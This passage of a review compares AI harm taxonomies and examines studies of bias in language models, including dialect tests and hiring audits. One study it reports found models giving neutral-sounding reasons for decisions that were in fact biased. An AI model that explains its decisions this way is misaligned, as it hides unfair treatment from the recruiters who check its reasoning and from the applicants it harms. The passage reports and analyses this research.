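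Rules are also an imperfect guide to harm because governments can ban things for their own benefit. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* points out that some of the Chinese entries, such as "subverting state power", amount to censorship. The taxonomy shows what authorities and companies had prohibited or warned about by 2024, and it is the basis for *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a test of language models.

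The US standards agency NIST has a much shorter list, the Generative AI Profile, also known as NIST AI 600-1. Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, wrote it under the same executive order as a companion to the agency's general framework for AI risks, which organisations may use voluntarily. It has twelve categories, ranging from weapons information to the integrity of the value chain, as FINOS's *NIST AI 600-1* summarises it. In alphabetical order of their official names, they are:

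1. information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
2. confabulation, or confident false statements
3. dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. data privacy
5. environmental impacts
6. harmful bias and homogenization
7. human-AI configuration, or how people and AI systems work together
8. information integrity
9. information security
10. intellectual property
11. obscene or degrading content
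12. value chain integrity, which concerns parts and data from other suppliers

These twelve categories do not follow a single principle. Some describe a model's output, while others concern its users, its suppliers or the natural environment. The slanted summaries fit easily under harmful bias, which is a separate category from hateful content. No category name refers to employment, income or economic power, so the translator has no obvious place.

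### By what the model writes

A narrower approach is to look only at the text that a model produces. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe a standard test of chatbots by MLCommons, a nonprofit organisation that develops benchmarks for AI. An open working group, mostly researchers and engineers, chose the categories by consensus. There are twelve, in three groups:

- Physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
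- Nonphysical hazards are nonviolent crimes, intellectual property violations, defamation, hate and privacy violations.
- Contextual hazards are sexual content and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law. Testers can leave these out when they do not matter for a product.

The working group chose the word "hazard" deliberately, because it designed the taxonomy to let people and software judge whether a reply is acceptable, not to assess the risk of actual harm. Each category therefore defines acceptable and unacceptable replies. A reply counts as hate if it demeans or dehumanises people because of sensitive personal characteristics, whereas demeaning them for their profession or political affiliation is acceptable. Medical advice is acceptable if it comes with a suitable disclaimer, and annotators do not check whether it is correct.

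Version 1.0 does not cover bias. The slanted job summaries would pass because they contain no insult, and each may look reasonable on its own. The slant appears only when someone compares summaries of similar applications from different groups. A separate MLCommons project is working on this problem for gender stereotypes. It compares how positive or negative the replies are to pairs of prompts that differ only in the gender of the person they describe.

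A test of single replies also can't detect the translator's loss, since a perfect translation may be why they lost their clients. The scheme covers economic harm mainly through crimes such as fraud and labour trafficking. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge these limits, listing bias among the hazards they do not test and environmental impact among those they consider "untestable". They also note that a global team wrote the guidelines in American English and in line with US cultural norms. What counts as demeaning may differ elsewhere.

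### By ethical theory

In the remaining scheme, Khan and Prithula try to justify their choice of harms. Their paper, *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026), presents a list meant to be acceptable to people with different moral views. It identifies at least 66 types of harm in eleven categories. Five categories cover harm to things beyond the individual: the environment; digital technology; physical infrastructure; the economy and companies; and society, culture and politics. The other six cover physical, psychological, reputational, social, political or legal, and financial or occupational harm to individuals.

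Khan and Prithula then rated the categories according to eleven ethical theories, including utilitarianism (which judges actions by their effect on well-being), deontology (which judges them by duties) and environmental ethics. They decided whether each theory would condemn each category of harm directly, indirectly or only under certain conditions, or would be neutral. They report a "strong" consensus on nine categories and a "moderate" one on the other two, digital harm and financial or occupational harm.

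The statistics behind this consensus provide very little evidence for it. The published averages correspond to 3 points for direct condemnation, 2 for indirect and 1 for conditional, and the test checks only whether the average differs from zero. Since Khan and Prithula rated no theory as neutral on any category, every score was at least 1 and a significant result was certain. The ratings are more useful as a summary of how one might argue for each category. They also come after the categories, which are divided by who or what suffers the harm, not by the theories.

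Unlike Abercrombie's team, Khan and Prithula designed their categories to be mutually exclusive. To check this, they asked whether removing each category would leave some harm that the others could not cover, and all eleven passed. But this test shows only that each category covers something the others don't, so two categories that shared half their contents could both pass. For example, "workforce and employment harm" is under economic and corporate harm, while "job loss and economic insecurity" is under financial or occupational harm. The translator fits the second and might also fit the first.

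The taxonomy also classes discrimination against individuals as a financial or occupational harm. This fits the applicants who lost interviews, but not someone whom a chatbot insults because of their religion. As evidence that the list is complete, the researchers report that it covers all the harms in the AIAAIC incidents and that they also tried it on harms from 16 works of science fiction. They consider who the victim is, how long the harm lasts and whether it is reversible separately from the type of harm, so two harms of the same type can differ in severity.

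### The schemes side by side

The table compares the eight schemes. Only the NIST profile and AILuminate have no clear category for loss of work. Both are meant for people who manage or test AI products, who can examine a product's output more easily than its effect on employment.

| Scheme | Source material | Dividing principle | Top level | Place of discrimination | Place of socioeconomic harm |
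|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelby and colleagues | 172 articles and frameworks | Kind of harm and its scale | 5 categories | Representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms | Economic loss is allocative; macro socio-economic harms are social system harms |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | Incident record, earlier taxonomies, rights charters | Interest that suffers | 9 types | Mainly human rights; stereotyping is societal and cultural | Financial and business; societal and cultural; political and economic |
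| Solaiman and colleagues | Expert workshops and literature reviews | Base system or society | 2 parts, with 7 and 5 categories | Bias and disparate performance in the system; inequality in society | Mostly in society; financial costs and moderation labour in the system |
| Domínguez Hernández and colleagues | 167 papers | Topic, then level of impact | 14 categories on 3 levels | Bias and societal prejudices; unreliable performance | Systemic social and economic harms |
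| *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* | 8 government and 16 company policies | What the rules restrict or warn about | 4 categories | Legal and rights-related risks; hate is a content safety risk | Economic harm, under societal risks |
| NIST profile (Autio and colleagues) | Work under a US executive order | No single principle | 12 risks | Harmful bias and homogenization | No category of its own |
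| Ghosh and colleagues | Consensus of a working group | Content of the reply | 3 groups, with 12 hazards | Hate only; bias is not covered | Only as crime, such as fraud |
| Khan and Prithula | Existing literature and ethical theories | Who or what suffers | 2 domains, with 11 categories | Financial or occupational harm | Economic and corporate harm; financial or occupational harm |

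## What happens when dozens of taxonomies are merged into one?

Taxonomies often use the same word for different risks, or name the same risk differently. "Privacy", for example, can refer to a model that leaks its training data or to freedom from government surveillance. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) addresses this confusion by collecting existing taxonomies in a public database and re-sorting their contents under common headings. Most of the team work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or the University of Queensland.

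The version they published in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026 contains 1,725 entries from 74 documents, including all three DeepMind papers and six of the eight schemes in the table above. The number of distinct dangers is smaller, because the same danger appears again for each document that lists it, and the total includes both broad headings, such as "privacy risks", and narrower entries, such as leaks of sensitive information.

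The team sorted the entries in two ways. Their Causal Taxonomy asks three questions about each risk:

- **Entity:** does a human or an AI system cause it?
- **Intent:** is it an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- **Timing:** does it arise before or after people start using the system?

Each question also has the answer "other", for risks that fit both options or are too vague to classify, which makes 27 possible combinations. The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm. It groups 24 subdomains into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.

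### Which documents qualified

In April 2024 the team searched an index of academic research and seven collections of preprints. Together with references from the papers they found and suggestions from experts, the search produced 17,288 records. Two researchers screened titles and abstracts using software that put the most likely candidates first. They stopped after 7,945 records, and the team kept 43 documents. The first release, in August 2024, contained about 770 risks, and three updates had followed by December 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025). The updates added 31 documents, mostly from outside recommendations.

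To qualify, a document had to be in English and propose a broad classification of AI risks. The team excluded works on a single type of risk, such as unfair decision-making, and works on a single industry or place. That makes sense for a collection of taxonomies, but it leaves out specialist research on bias and on employment. The language rule also excludes classifications available only in other languages, such as Chinese or Spanish. Almost half the documents come from the United States or the United Kingdom, though eleven have a corresponding author in China.

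### Best-fit framework synthesis, step by step

The team built the two taxonomies using best-fit framework synthesis, a method health researchers developed for combining interview studies. Reviewers borrow a published model, sort the evidence into its categories and change the model where the evidence does not fit. Dixon-Woods (2011), in *Using framework-based synthesis for conducting reviews of qualitative studies*, suggested that the method suits urgent policy questions, where reviewers must balance depth against speed.

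Carroll, Booth and colleagues (2013), in *"Best fit" framework synthesis*, applied the method to employees' views of efforts to reduce smoking at work. They found five relevant papers, combined their models because they had no good reason to prefer one, and sorted the findings of 15 studies into the combined model. In this method, findings that do not fit show what the starting model lacks. Here they produced six new themes, including employers' legal duties and the convenience of a programme. All six concerned the workplace or the programme itself, which were largely missing from the original models because those focused on personal behaviour.

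For the Domain Taxonomy, the steps were as follows:

1. **Choose a starting scheme.** Slattery's team took DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy because it was widely cited, covered common categories and had gone through several versions.
2. **Turn it into coding rules.** They used DeepMind's descriptions to decide which risks belonged in each category.
3. **Code a sample.** One author, Alexander Saeri, tried to place 100 risks.
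4. **Revise.** The commonest leftovers concerned the safety and failures of AI systems, attacks on them, and competition or weak governance. The team added a seventh domain and several new entries.
5. **Repeat.** Saeri coded another 100 risks and rechecked the first 100. The team then broadened the labels to cover AI systems other than language models.
6. **Code the rest.** Saeri coded the remaining 577 risks of the first release. After comments from the other authors, the team split one entry in two, separating AI systems that pursue their own goals from those that merely have dangerous capabilities.

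The first release of the database had 23 subdomains. Later updates added about 950 risks, more than half of its current entries, but only one subdomain, for risks that arise when several AI systems interact. The categories may have changed so little because they fit well, but coders working from a settled list also have a reason to place each new risk in an existing category.

The team built the Causal Taxonomy in the same way, starting from a 2016 scheme by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. His scheme sorts the ways AI could become dangerous by timing (before or after deployment) and by cause (on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently). Coders found "cause" too broad, so the team replaced it with "actor". The team then changed "actor" to "entity" because one expert objected that an AI tool is no more an actor than a gun is.

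Carroll's team had two reviewers code every study independently. In the repository, one person coded each risk and discussed it with the team where necessary. One author still both extracts and codes the risks for the updates, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024). Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that using two people would reduce bias and error, and they have not tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. They took more care over the search, in which two people independently screened the titles and abstracts.

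The choice of starting scheme also affects the merged taxonomy. Carroll, Booth and Cooper, in *A worked example of "best fit" framework synthesis* (2011), warned that an apparently suitable model may fit only a small part of the evidence. DeepMind's taxonomy fit well, since six of the seven domains are recognisably its six areas. Even so, a coder who starts with DeepMind's categories will tend to read other people's risks in DeepMind's terms. Slattery and colleagues call this effect a "lens" and tried to limit it by coding each risk according to its author's exact wording. The effect remains in the merged taxonomy, where job losses and carbon emissions share a domain because DeepMind had put them together. A team that started from Shelby's scheme might have kept allocative and representational harm apart.

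### What the revisions did to the categories

The table follows DeepMind's entries on discrimination and socioeconomic harm through the two main revisions.

| DeepMind's entry in 2022 | After the first 100 risks | After the second 100 risks |
|---|---|---|
| Social stereotypes and unfair discrimination | Social stereotypes, unfair discrimination | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation |
| Exclusionary norms | Misrepresentation and exclusion | No separate entry |
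| Hate speech and offensive language | Offensive content | Exposure to toxic content |
| Lower performance for some languages and social groups | Unchanged | Unequal performance across groups |
| Stereotypes from an assistant's implied gender or ethnicity | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| Increasing inequality and negative effects on job quality | Unchanged | Increased inequality and decline in employment quality |
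| Undermining creative economies | Undermining economic and cultural value of human effort | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
| Disparate access to benefits | Unfair distribution of benefits | Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits |
| Environmental harms from operating models | Environmental damage | Environmental harm |
| None | Race dynamics and competitive pressure | Competitive dynamics |
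| None | Governance failure | Governance failure |

Five entries on discrimination became three, while four on socioeconomic and environmental harm became six.

Exclusionary norms disappeared as a separate category over two revisions. The first combined exclusion with misrepresentation, and the second merged both into unfair discrimination and dropped "exclusion" from the name. The short definition of the merged subdomain begins with "unequal treatment of individuals or groups". That does not obviously cover a model that defines a family as a married couple with children, because every user gets the same answer. A coder could still file the case there because the definition also mentions "unfair representation", but the documents that deal with exclusionary norms can no longer be counted separately.

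The first revision removed the entry for stereotypes implied by an assistant's gender or ethnicity, which presumably belong under unfair discrimination too. Carroll and colleagues recommend explaining why any theme from the starting model is missing from the final one. Slattery's team explain their broader labels but give no reason for either of these losses.

One advantage of the merger is that it can keep the harms from a single case together. In the case of the slanted job summaries, Shelby's scheme puts the demeaning portrayal and the lost interviews in separate categories. The repository covers both in one subdomain, whose longer description mentions hiring that excludes qualified candidates.

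In the socioeconomic group, the entry on access changed the most. DeepMind's version covered people who could not benefit from language models because they lacked the hardware, software or skills. The first revision broadened this to the unfair distribution of benefits, and the second added the concentration of power. The definition now starts with the companies and governments that gain power and treats unequal benefits as a consequence. A village school without an internet connection would miss out even if a thousand small firms made AI models, but this kind of exclusion no longer has its own entry.

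The entry on creative economies grew to include all human effort with economic or cultural value, such as coding and invention. The case of the translator who lost most of their clients could therefore fall under either the devaluation of human effort or the decline in employment.

The two additions, competitive dynamics and governance failure, are mostly causes of harm. Developers racing each other may release unsafe systems, which could cause anything from a biased loan decision to a cyberattack. The two additions make the domain larger without adding to its account of who loses work or income. Together with environmental harm, they make up about half of the domain's risks.

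The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) also sorts more than 1,000 AI governance documents by criteria that include the risks they cover.

### How many documents cover each harm

For each subdomain, the next table gives the share of documents that include it, its share of all coded risks, and the entity that causes its risks, according to the documents. All figures are percentages.

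| Subdomain | Documents | All coded risks | Human cause | AI cause | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63 | 6 | 13 | 71 | 16 |
| Exposure to toxic content | 33 | 8 | 9 | 84 | 7 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 16 | 1 | 24 | 59 | 18 |
| Power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits | 41 | 4 | 69 | 6 | 25 |
| Increased inequality and decline in employment quality | 44 | 4 | 46 | 33 | 20 |
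| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 32 | 2 | 48 | 35 | 16 |

Unfair discrimination appears in more documents than any other subdomain. Unequal performance appears in only twelve, three of which are successive versions of DeepMind's taxonomy. That count probably understates how many people have written about the problem, because the repository's long description of power centralization also mentions worse performance for some languages and cultures. A coder could have filed poor answers to a Javanese speaker there instead.

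The socioeconomic figures contain similar distortions. Shelby's scheme includes unemployment and the exploitation of workers, but it is not among the 44 per cent of documents counted as covering inequality and employment. The coder probably assigned its broad socioeconomic category only to power centralization. The NIST profile and AILuminate do count towards the 32 per cent for the devaluation of human effort, although neither has a clear category for loss of work. They probably count because this subdomain also covers copyright and both have a category for intellectual property.

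Totals for a whole domain are even harder to interpret. About 77 per cent of the documents include a socioeconomic or environmental harm, one of the highest figures for any domain. But one of these documents is a paper on how AI harms animals, counted because the team classified its contents as environmental harm. Slattery and colleagues hope that their review will reduce duplication, and they give new taxonomies that include this domain as an example of such duplication. That advice seems premature, because each of the domain's six subdomains appears in fewer than half of the documents.

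The documents cover between one and twenty of the 24 subdomains, with a median of eight. DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy covers thirteen, even though it was the starting point. The team think such partial coverage may leave gaps in how organisations manage risk. This is a fair concern if a company uses one short taxonomy as its only checklist. But many of the documents were never meant to be complete. A paper about interactions between AI systems, for example, covers only that subdomain.

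The team left about 13 per cent of the 1,725 entries out of the Domain Taxonomy because they lacked detail or did not fit its definition of a risk. It also left out of the Causal Taxonomy some entries that were too broad, such as "damage to political and economic institutions". Harms to a whole society may be more likely to be excluded for this reason than specific faults in a model's output.

### Who or what gets the blame

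Authors tend to present discrimination as something an AI system does unintentionally. That is how 64 per cent of the risks under unfair discrimination are coded. The figure for unequal performance is 59 per cent, but that subdomain contains only about 17 risks, judging by the published percentages, so recoding one would change the figure by about six points.

Socioeconomic risks have more varied causes. Authors attribute 69 per cent of the risks under power centralization to people and 6 per cent to AI. For inequality and employment, the most common combination of entity and intent is intentional human action, which accounts for only 25 per cent of the risks, followed by several combinations in which the intent is unclear. "Intentional" means only that the result was expected, so a publisher that replaces its translators to save money counts as acting intentionally even if it wishes them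 no harm.

The difference between the two groups is partly one of wording. The team's coding guide lists choosing poor training data as an example of a human cause, but its example of an unintentional risk is an AI system that "inadvertently" becomes biased because of incomplete data. The same bias can therefore be coded as human-caused if a paper says that developers chose unbalanced data, or as AI-caused if it says that the model picked up the bias from that data. The slanted job summaries could be coded either way. Timing raises the same problem. Developers choose the training data before anyone uses the model, yet 61 per cent of unfair-discrimination risks are coded as arising after deployment and only 16 per cent before it.

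The causal figures are therefore a doubtful guide to remedies. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks from human decisions by requiring training, and risks from AI systems through technical standards. For bias, this could lead regulators to focus on the model when the problem came from a developer's decision. They acknowledge that many "AI risks" call for human action during design, and that assigning each risk to a person or a machine simplifies cases where both contribute.

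The overall shares also depend on which documents are in the collection. In the first release, 51 per cent of the risks were attributed to AI systems and 34 per cent to humans, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. By March 2026 the figures were 42 and 38 per cent. The change most likely reflects the added documents and is not evidence that people had become more dangerous or AI less so.

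### Why a count of mentions does not measure importance

The repository doesn't record how likely or severe a risk is. When the team calculate the share of documents that cover a subject, a passing mention of unemployment counts the same as a chapter on it. When they calculate the share of risks, a subject scores higher if documents split it into more entries. Toxic content appears in about half as many documents as unfair discrimination but accounts for more of the risks, because each document that covers it has roughly five entries on it, against two for discrimination. Lists of forbidden content have separate entries for violence, pornography, extremism and so on, whereas an author may need only one for biased hiring.

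The documents are not independent of one another either. Six come from DeepMind, more than from any other organisation, and others are successive editions of the same work, such as two versions of the MLCommons benchmark. Authors also borrow from one another, as Shelby's team did from DeepMind. If ten taxonomies include a risk because an influential paper listed it, the count rises by ten without any new evidence that the risk is real or serious.

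A low count is equally ambiguous. Only 3 per cent of the documents discuss the welfare of AI systems, and 7 per cent discuss risks from several systems interacting. Slattery and colleagues think both topics deserve more attention. They may be right, but the low figures cannot show this, because taxonomies rarely include trivial risks either. They also point out that the right balance between risks before and after deployment depends on evidence about frequency and severity, which they did not collect.

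Slattery has since worked on a study, described by MIT's Sloan business school, that asked experts over several rounds to judge the 24 kinds of risk for the years 2025 to 2030. The experts considered two scenarios, one in which organisations and governments carry on as they are and one in which they take cost-effective precautions. Their answers are opinions and may be wrong, but they are about how much damage each risk might do rather than how many authors listed it as a category.

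## What do the taxonomies count as discrimination?

The first area of DeepMind's taxonomy contains four kinds of harm: stereotypes and unfair treatment, hateful or toxic language, exclusionary norms, and worse performance for some languages and social groups. Other schemes spread the same four over several categories. In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues traced these harms to a common mechanism. The better a model matches its training text, the more faithfully it reproduces the prejudice in that text, so it can do its task well and still cause harm. Worse performance has a related cause, which is that some people's language hardly appears in the text.

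### Stereotypes and unfair treatment

In the 2021 report, a stereotype is a harmful association between a trait and a social identity. Unfair discrimination means treating people differently, or giving them different access to resources, because of traits such as sex, religion or age. The two share an entry in the taxonomy, and one can lead to the other. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of a system Amazon built to rank job applicants by their CVs. It had learned from the company's past hiring to mark down CVs that mentioned women's activities, such as a women's chess club. Developers corrected how it treated the word "women's", but the bias against women remained, and Amazon gave up the project.

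Some stereotypes show up in a single output. For example, when researchers gave GPT-3 analogies to complete, it matched "Muslim" with "terrorist" in 23 per cent of cases. Other stereotypes are visible only across many outputs, so testers need a large sample to find them. A model whose villains are always men is stereotyping, even though one story with a male villain is harmless.

### What makes a portrayal harmful?

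Crawford defined representational harm by its result, the subordination of a group. This definition left open whether the harm lies in the output, in a reader's mind or in the group's position in society, and three later papers gave different answers.

Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, locate it in the group's position. They studied software that adds descriptive tags to photographs, and identified four ways in which a tag, or a missing tag, can lower a group's standing:

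- **Reifying** a group means treating its boundaries as natural and fixed, as when software sorts every face into male or female.
- **Stereotyping** applies an overgeneralised belief, for example by tagging female doctors as nurses.
- **Demeaning** suggests that a group deserves less respect. Tagging a religious community's wedding clothes as a "costume" does this without any insult.
- **Erasing** ignores a group or its importance. The tags "people", "walking" and "street" are accurate for a photograph of suffragists on a march, but they leave out what the march was about.

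On this account, a representational harm affects all members of a group by damaging the group's standing, and is not a harm to any particular person.

The team also matched these harms with five kinds of test. A tester can count tags that are known to be offensive, compare how often each tag occurs for different groups, compare accuracy, change one feature of a picture to see whether the tags change, or examine the software's internal representations. Each kind of test can detect all four harms, so the choice of test does not show which harm the tester was looking for. Fixing one harm can also cause another. Deleting every tag for gender stops the software from reifying gender, but it also erases the women from the tags for the photograph of the march.

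Chien and Danks (2024), in *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, object that most definitions of representational harm cover only behaviour, such as derogatory language or violence. They want to include changes in what people think and feel. Suppose a lender's software rates someone as a poor risk but approves the loan anyway. The borrower has lost no resource but may think less of themselves, which Chien and Danks count as a representational harm. Psychologists already have questionnaires for some of these effects, including social anxiety and distress.

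Chien and Danks concede that a survey after every conversation would annoy users and produce biased answers, so testers would often still have to infer people's thoughts from their behaviour. They also argue that a negative association is not always wrong. A model that links little schooling with poor credit may describe the economy accurately, and the information could help a government decide whom to support.

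Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, separate what a system does from what happens as a result. Speech act theory, which the philosopher J. L. Austin set out in 1962, treats an utterance as an action. For example, the words "Can you pass the salt?" form a question about someone's ability. A speaker who says them at dinner is performing the act of requesting, and the effect, if it succeeds, is that someone passes the salt. A physiotherapist who put the same question to a patient with an injured arm would be performing a different act, that of asking whether the patient is able to do it.

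In this framework, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are acts, and the representational harm is their effect of entrenching a social hierarchy. A stereotyping sentence presents the members of a group as similar to each other and different from everyone else, and treats some trait as a sign of truly belonging to the group. A demeaning sentence lowers a group's status without treating the trait as a sign of membership. An erasing sentence plays down differences that matter, for example by denying that bisexuality exists. Corvi and colleagues divide these acts into 36 patterns, some of which sound friendly. Calling a group "so brave in the face of so much adversity" counts as demeaning because it reduces people to a single flattering trait.

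This framework helps organize earlier lists. One of them put "lack of public participation" next to stereotyping, although people's withdrawal from public debate is an effect that no test of a model's output can measure. One weakness of the framework is Corvi and colleagues' claim that an output entrenches a hierarchy as soon as the system produces it. If so, every stereotyping sentence does harm by definition, even if nobody reads it, and that part of the harm can't be measured.

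The three accounts would treat the slanted job summaries differently. Katzman's team could find the harm by comparing summaries across groups. Chien and Danks would look for a change in what the recruiter or the applicant thinks. Corvi's framework is the least able to capture the harm, because it classifies individual utterances, and each summary may be polite and reasonable on its own. Corvi's team acknowledge that their approach is not based on how outputs are distributed.

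### How a paired test works

To show unfair treatment, a tester has to establish that a person's group, rather than something else about them, caused it. In a paired test, the model receives two versions of the same text that differ only in a signal of identity, such as a name or a dialect. Economists have long tested employers this way by sending them matched fictitious applications.

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name, with a typically White name on one and a typically Black name on the other. The tester gives the model each CV separately, and the model decides whether to offer an interview.

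| | Black-named CV: interview | Black-named CV: no interview |
|---|---|---|
| **White-named CV: interview** | 300 | 40 |
| **White-named CV: no interview** | 20 | 640 |

White-named candidates get 340 interviews (34 per cent) and Black-named candidates 320 (32 per cent), a gap of two percentage points. The 940 pairs in which both candidates got the same answer contribute nothing to the gap. All the evidence is in the 60 split pairs, which should divide roughly 30 to 30 if the model leans neither way. A standard check, McNemar's test, measures how far they depart from that:

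(|40 − 20| − 1)² ÷ (40 + 20) = 361 ÷ 60 ≈ 6.0

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so the model probably does favour White names.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on a much larger scale, using 24,024 pairs for each of fourteen models. GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, output "yes" for only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and for only the Black-named candidate in 443. The gap is (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, and McNemar's test statistic is about 186. For comparison, the paper cites a field experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 applications to large American firms and found a gap of 1.6 points within employers.

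Names can affect decisions even when the gap is zero. If the 60 split pairs in the small example had divided 30 to 30, the two groups would have had equal interview rates, but 60 decisions would still have depended on the name. In the study by Gao and colleagues, every model released since 2024, including those with no significant gap, gave split answers in at least 547 pairs, or 2.3 per cent. Some of those splits may have nothing to do with race, since a name can also suggest age or social class.

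### Dialect: the 2024 study and a newer one

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, used paired tests to look for prejudice that models do not express openly. They adapted a linguistics experiment in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects. The models instead read texts in African American English and in Standard American English, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up", none of which mentioned race. The team compared which adjectives, jobs and court verdicts the models associated with the writers.

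They tested twelve models, the newest of which was GPT-4. For three of the older model families, the five adjectives most strongly linked to African American English included "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid". These three adjectives were also among the top five that Americans had chosen for African Americans in studies from 1933 and 1951. The models were less likely to match speakers of the dialect with jobs such as professor or economist, and more likely to match them with cook or guard. In an imaginary murder trial, the models chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English.

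When Hofmann and colleagues asked openly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, although the models' strongest associations with African American English were all negative. The researchers concluded that training on people's ratings of answers, which both models had undergone, hides prejudice without removing it. They also tested Appalachian English and garbled text, and found that a general bias against non-standard writing could not adequately explain the results.

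The pattern persists in some later models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B rate 2,019 pairs of tweets, each expressing the same intent in the two dialects, from 1 to 5 on twelve traits. When the models rated one tweet at a time, they scored the Standard American English tweets better on nearly every trait, but most differences were small or moderate. "Articulation" had one of the largest gaps, at about 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations. When the models saw both tweets together, the differences generally grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3. A test that shows a model one text at a time could therefore underestimate the bias in a task such as ranking candidates.

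Naming the dialect in the prompt made the side-by-side gaps larger for GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to the 2024 finding by Hofmann's team that models are more positive when the subject is explicit. The two results could both be right, because Hofmann's team named a race and Kondapally's named a dialect. A model could have learned to describe African Americans positively and still rate their dialect as poor English. Kondapally's team also asked about the tweet rather than its author, so their ratings are less direct evidence of prejudice against people.

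### What recent hiring audits found

Three more audits changed the question Gao's team asked. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told models more about the employer. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked models for a salary as well as job suggestions and a written recommendation. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, removed the names and left only hints of ethnic background.

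| Audit | Models | Signal of identity | Sample | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 14, released from May 2023 to April 2026 | Name | 24,024 pairs for race and 48,048 for gender, per model | GPT-3.5 favoured White names by 2.12 points and men by 1.92. No later model significantly favoured either; the largest gaps were 3.0 points for Black names and 5.8 for women |
| Karvonen and Marks | Six, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet | Name or college | 111 IT résumés | Little bias with simple prompts; differences in interview rates of up to 12 per cent with realistic ones, in favour of Black and female candidates |
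| Keita and colleagues | Five, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini | Name, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words | 2,484 résumés in 12 versions each | Salary estimates 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher for men; racial differences less consistent |
| Chen and Xiao | Nine open-weight models | Community activities and interests | 620 versions of 20 résumés | Suitability scores within 0.13 points out of 100 for minority and Anglo candidates |

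These audits do not show that language models consistently discriminate against women and minorities in hiring. Gao and colleagues found no significant racial gap in four of the thirteen newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini. Seven favoured Black names even after a correction for the number of models tested, and two more did so only without the correction. The team describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that developers' efforts to train out prejudice overcorrected before stabilising. That is plausible, but their study includes only one older model.

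Their prompt was also very short, giving the firm, job title, place and date and asking for a yes or no. Karvonen and Marks found that such tests can be misleading. Their models showed almost no bias with short prompts, but when they added the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates, bias appeared in models that had seemed fair. Every prompt also warned against discrimination, so the experiment shows that warnings are unreliable but doesn't show how the models would have behaved without them.

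When Karvonen and Marks let the models reason before answering, the models gave neutral-sounding reasons even for biased decisions. A recruiter who checks each explanation would find nothing wrong, because the bias appears only when someone compares the two versions.

Deleting names does not solve the problem either. Models became biased when the only clue to a candidate's race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse, a historically Black college. This bias could have been a response to the college's prestige, so Karvonen and Marks tested whether race played a part. They averaged a model's internal activity over texts about Black people and over texts about White people, and took the difference between the averages as a "direction" for race. As the model processed a résumé, they moved its activity to the midpoint along that direction. This substantially reduced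 the gap between colleges, which suggests that the model had been using the college as a clue to race. Across all their tests, the method reduced bias to under 2.5 per cent.

Chen and Xiao (2026) make the same point about clues. The models they tested identified a candidate's background correctly in 76 per cent of cases from a short section on activities and interests, and in every case when the clues were explicit. Yet the models' suitability scores hardly differed between groups, so a model can recognise someone's ethnicity without acting on it. This null result is limited because all the résumés met every mandatory requirement and most models shortlisted all the candidates, which left no room for a difference.

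Chen and Xiao also showed how a test can create a bias. When they made models choose one of two résumés, candidates from minorities appeared to be selected at 0.39 times the rate for Anglo candidates. Most of this disparity came from irrelevant tendencies, such as choosing whichever résumé came first. When the models were allowed to declare a tie, seven of the nine did so at least 94 per cent of the time, and the disparity disappeared.

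The result also depends on which decision an audit tests. A DeepSeek model in Gao's audit favoured women for interviews by 2.12 points, while a DeepSeek model in Keita and colleagues' audit gave men higher salary estimates. If both patterns held in one company's software, women would get more interviews but lower salary offers.

But Keita's male and female résumés differed in their descriptions as well as the name. A man might be "decisive" and a "technical lead", and a woman "empathetic" and a "people manager", because people often describe men and women in such terms. To separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the name and pronouns, the team swapped the descriptions on 300 of the résumés. The masculine wording raised the salary estimate for all four models in this experiment, whichever name was at the top. The man's name and pronouns raised it for three of the four when the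 model played an ordinary recruiter, but for only one when it played a senior expert with fairness training. Where the effect of the name and pronouns was clear, it accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap.

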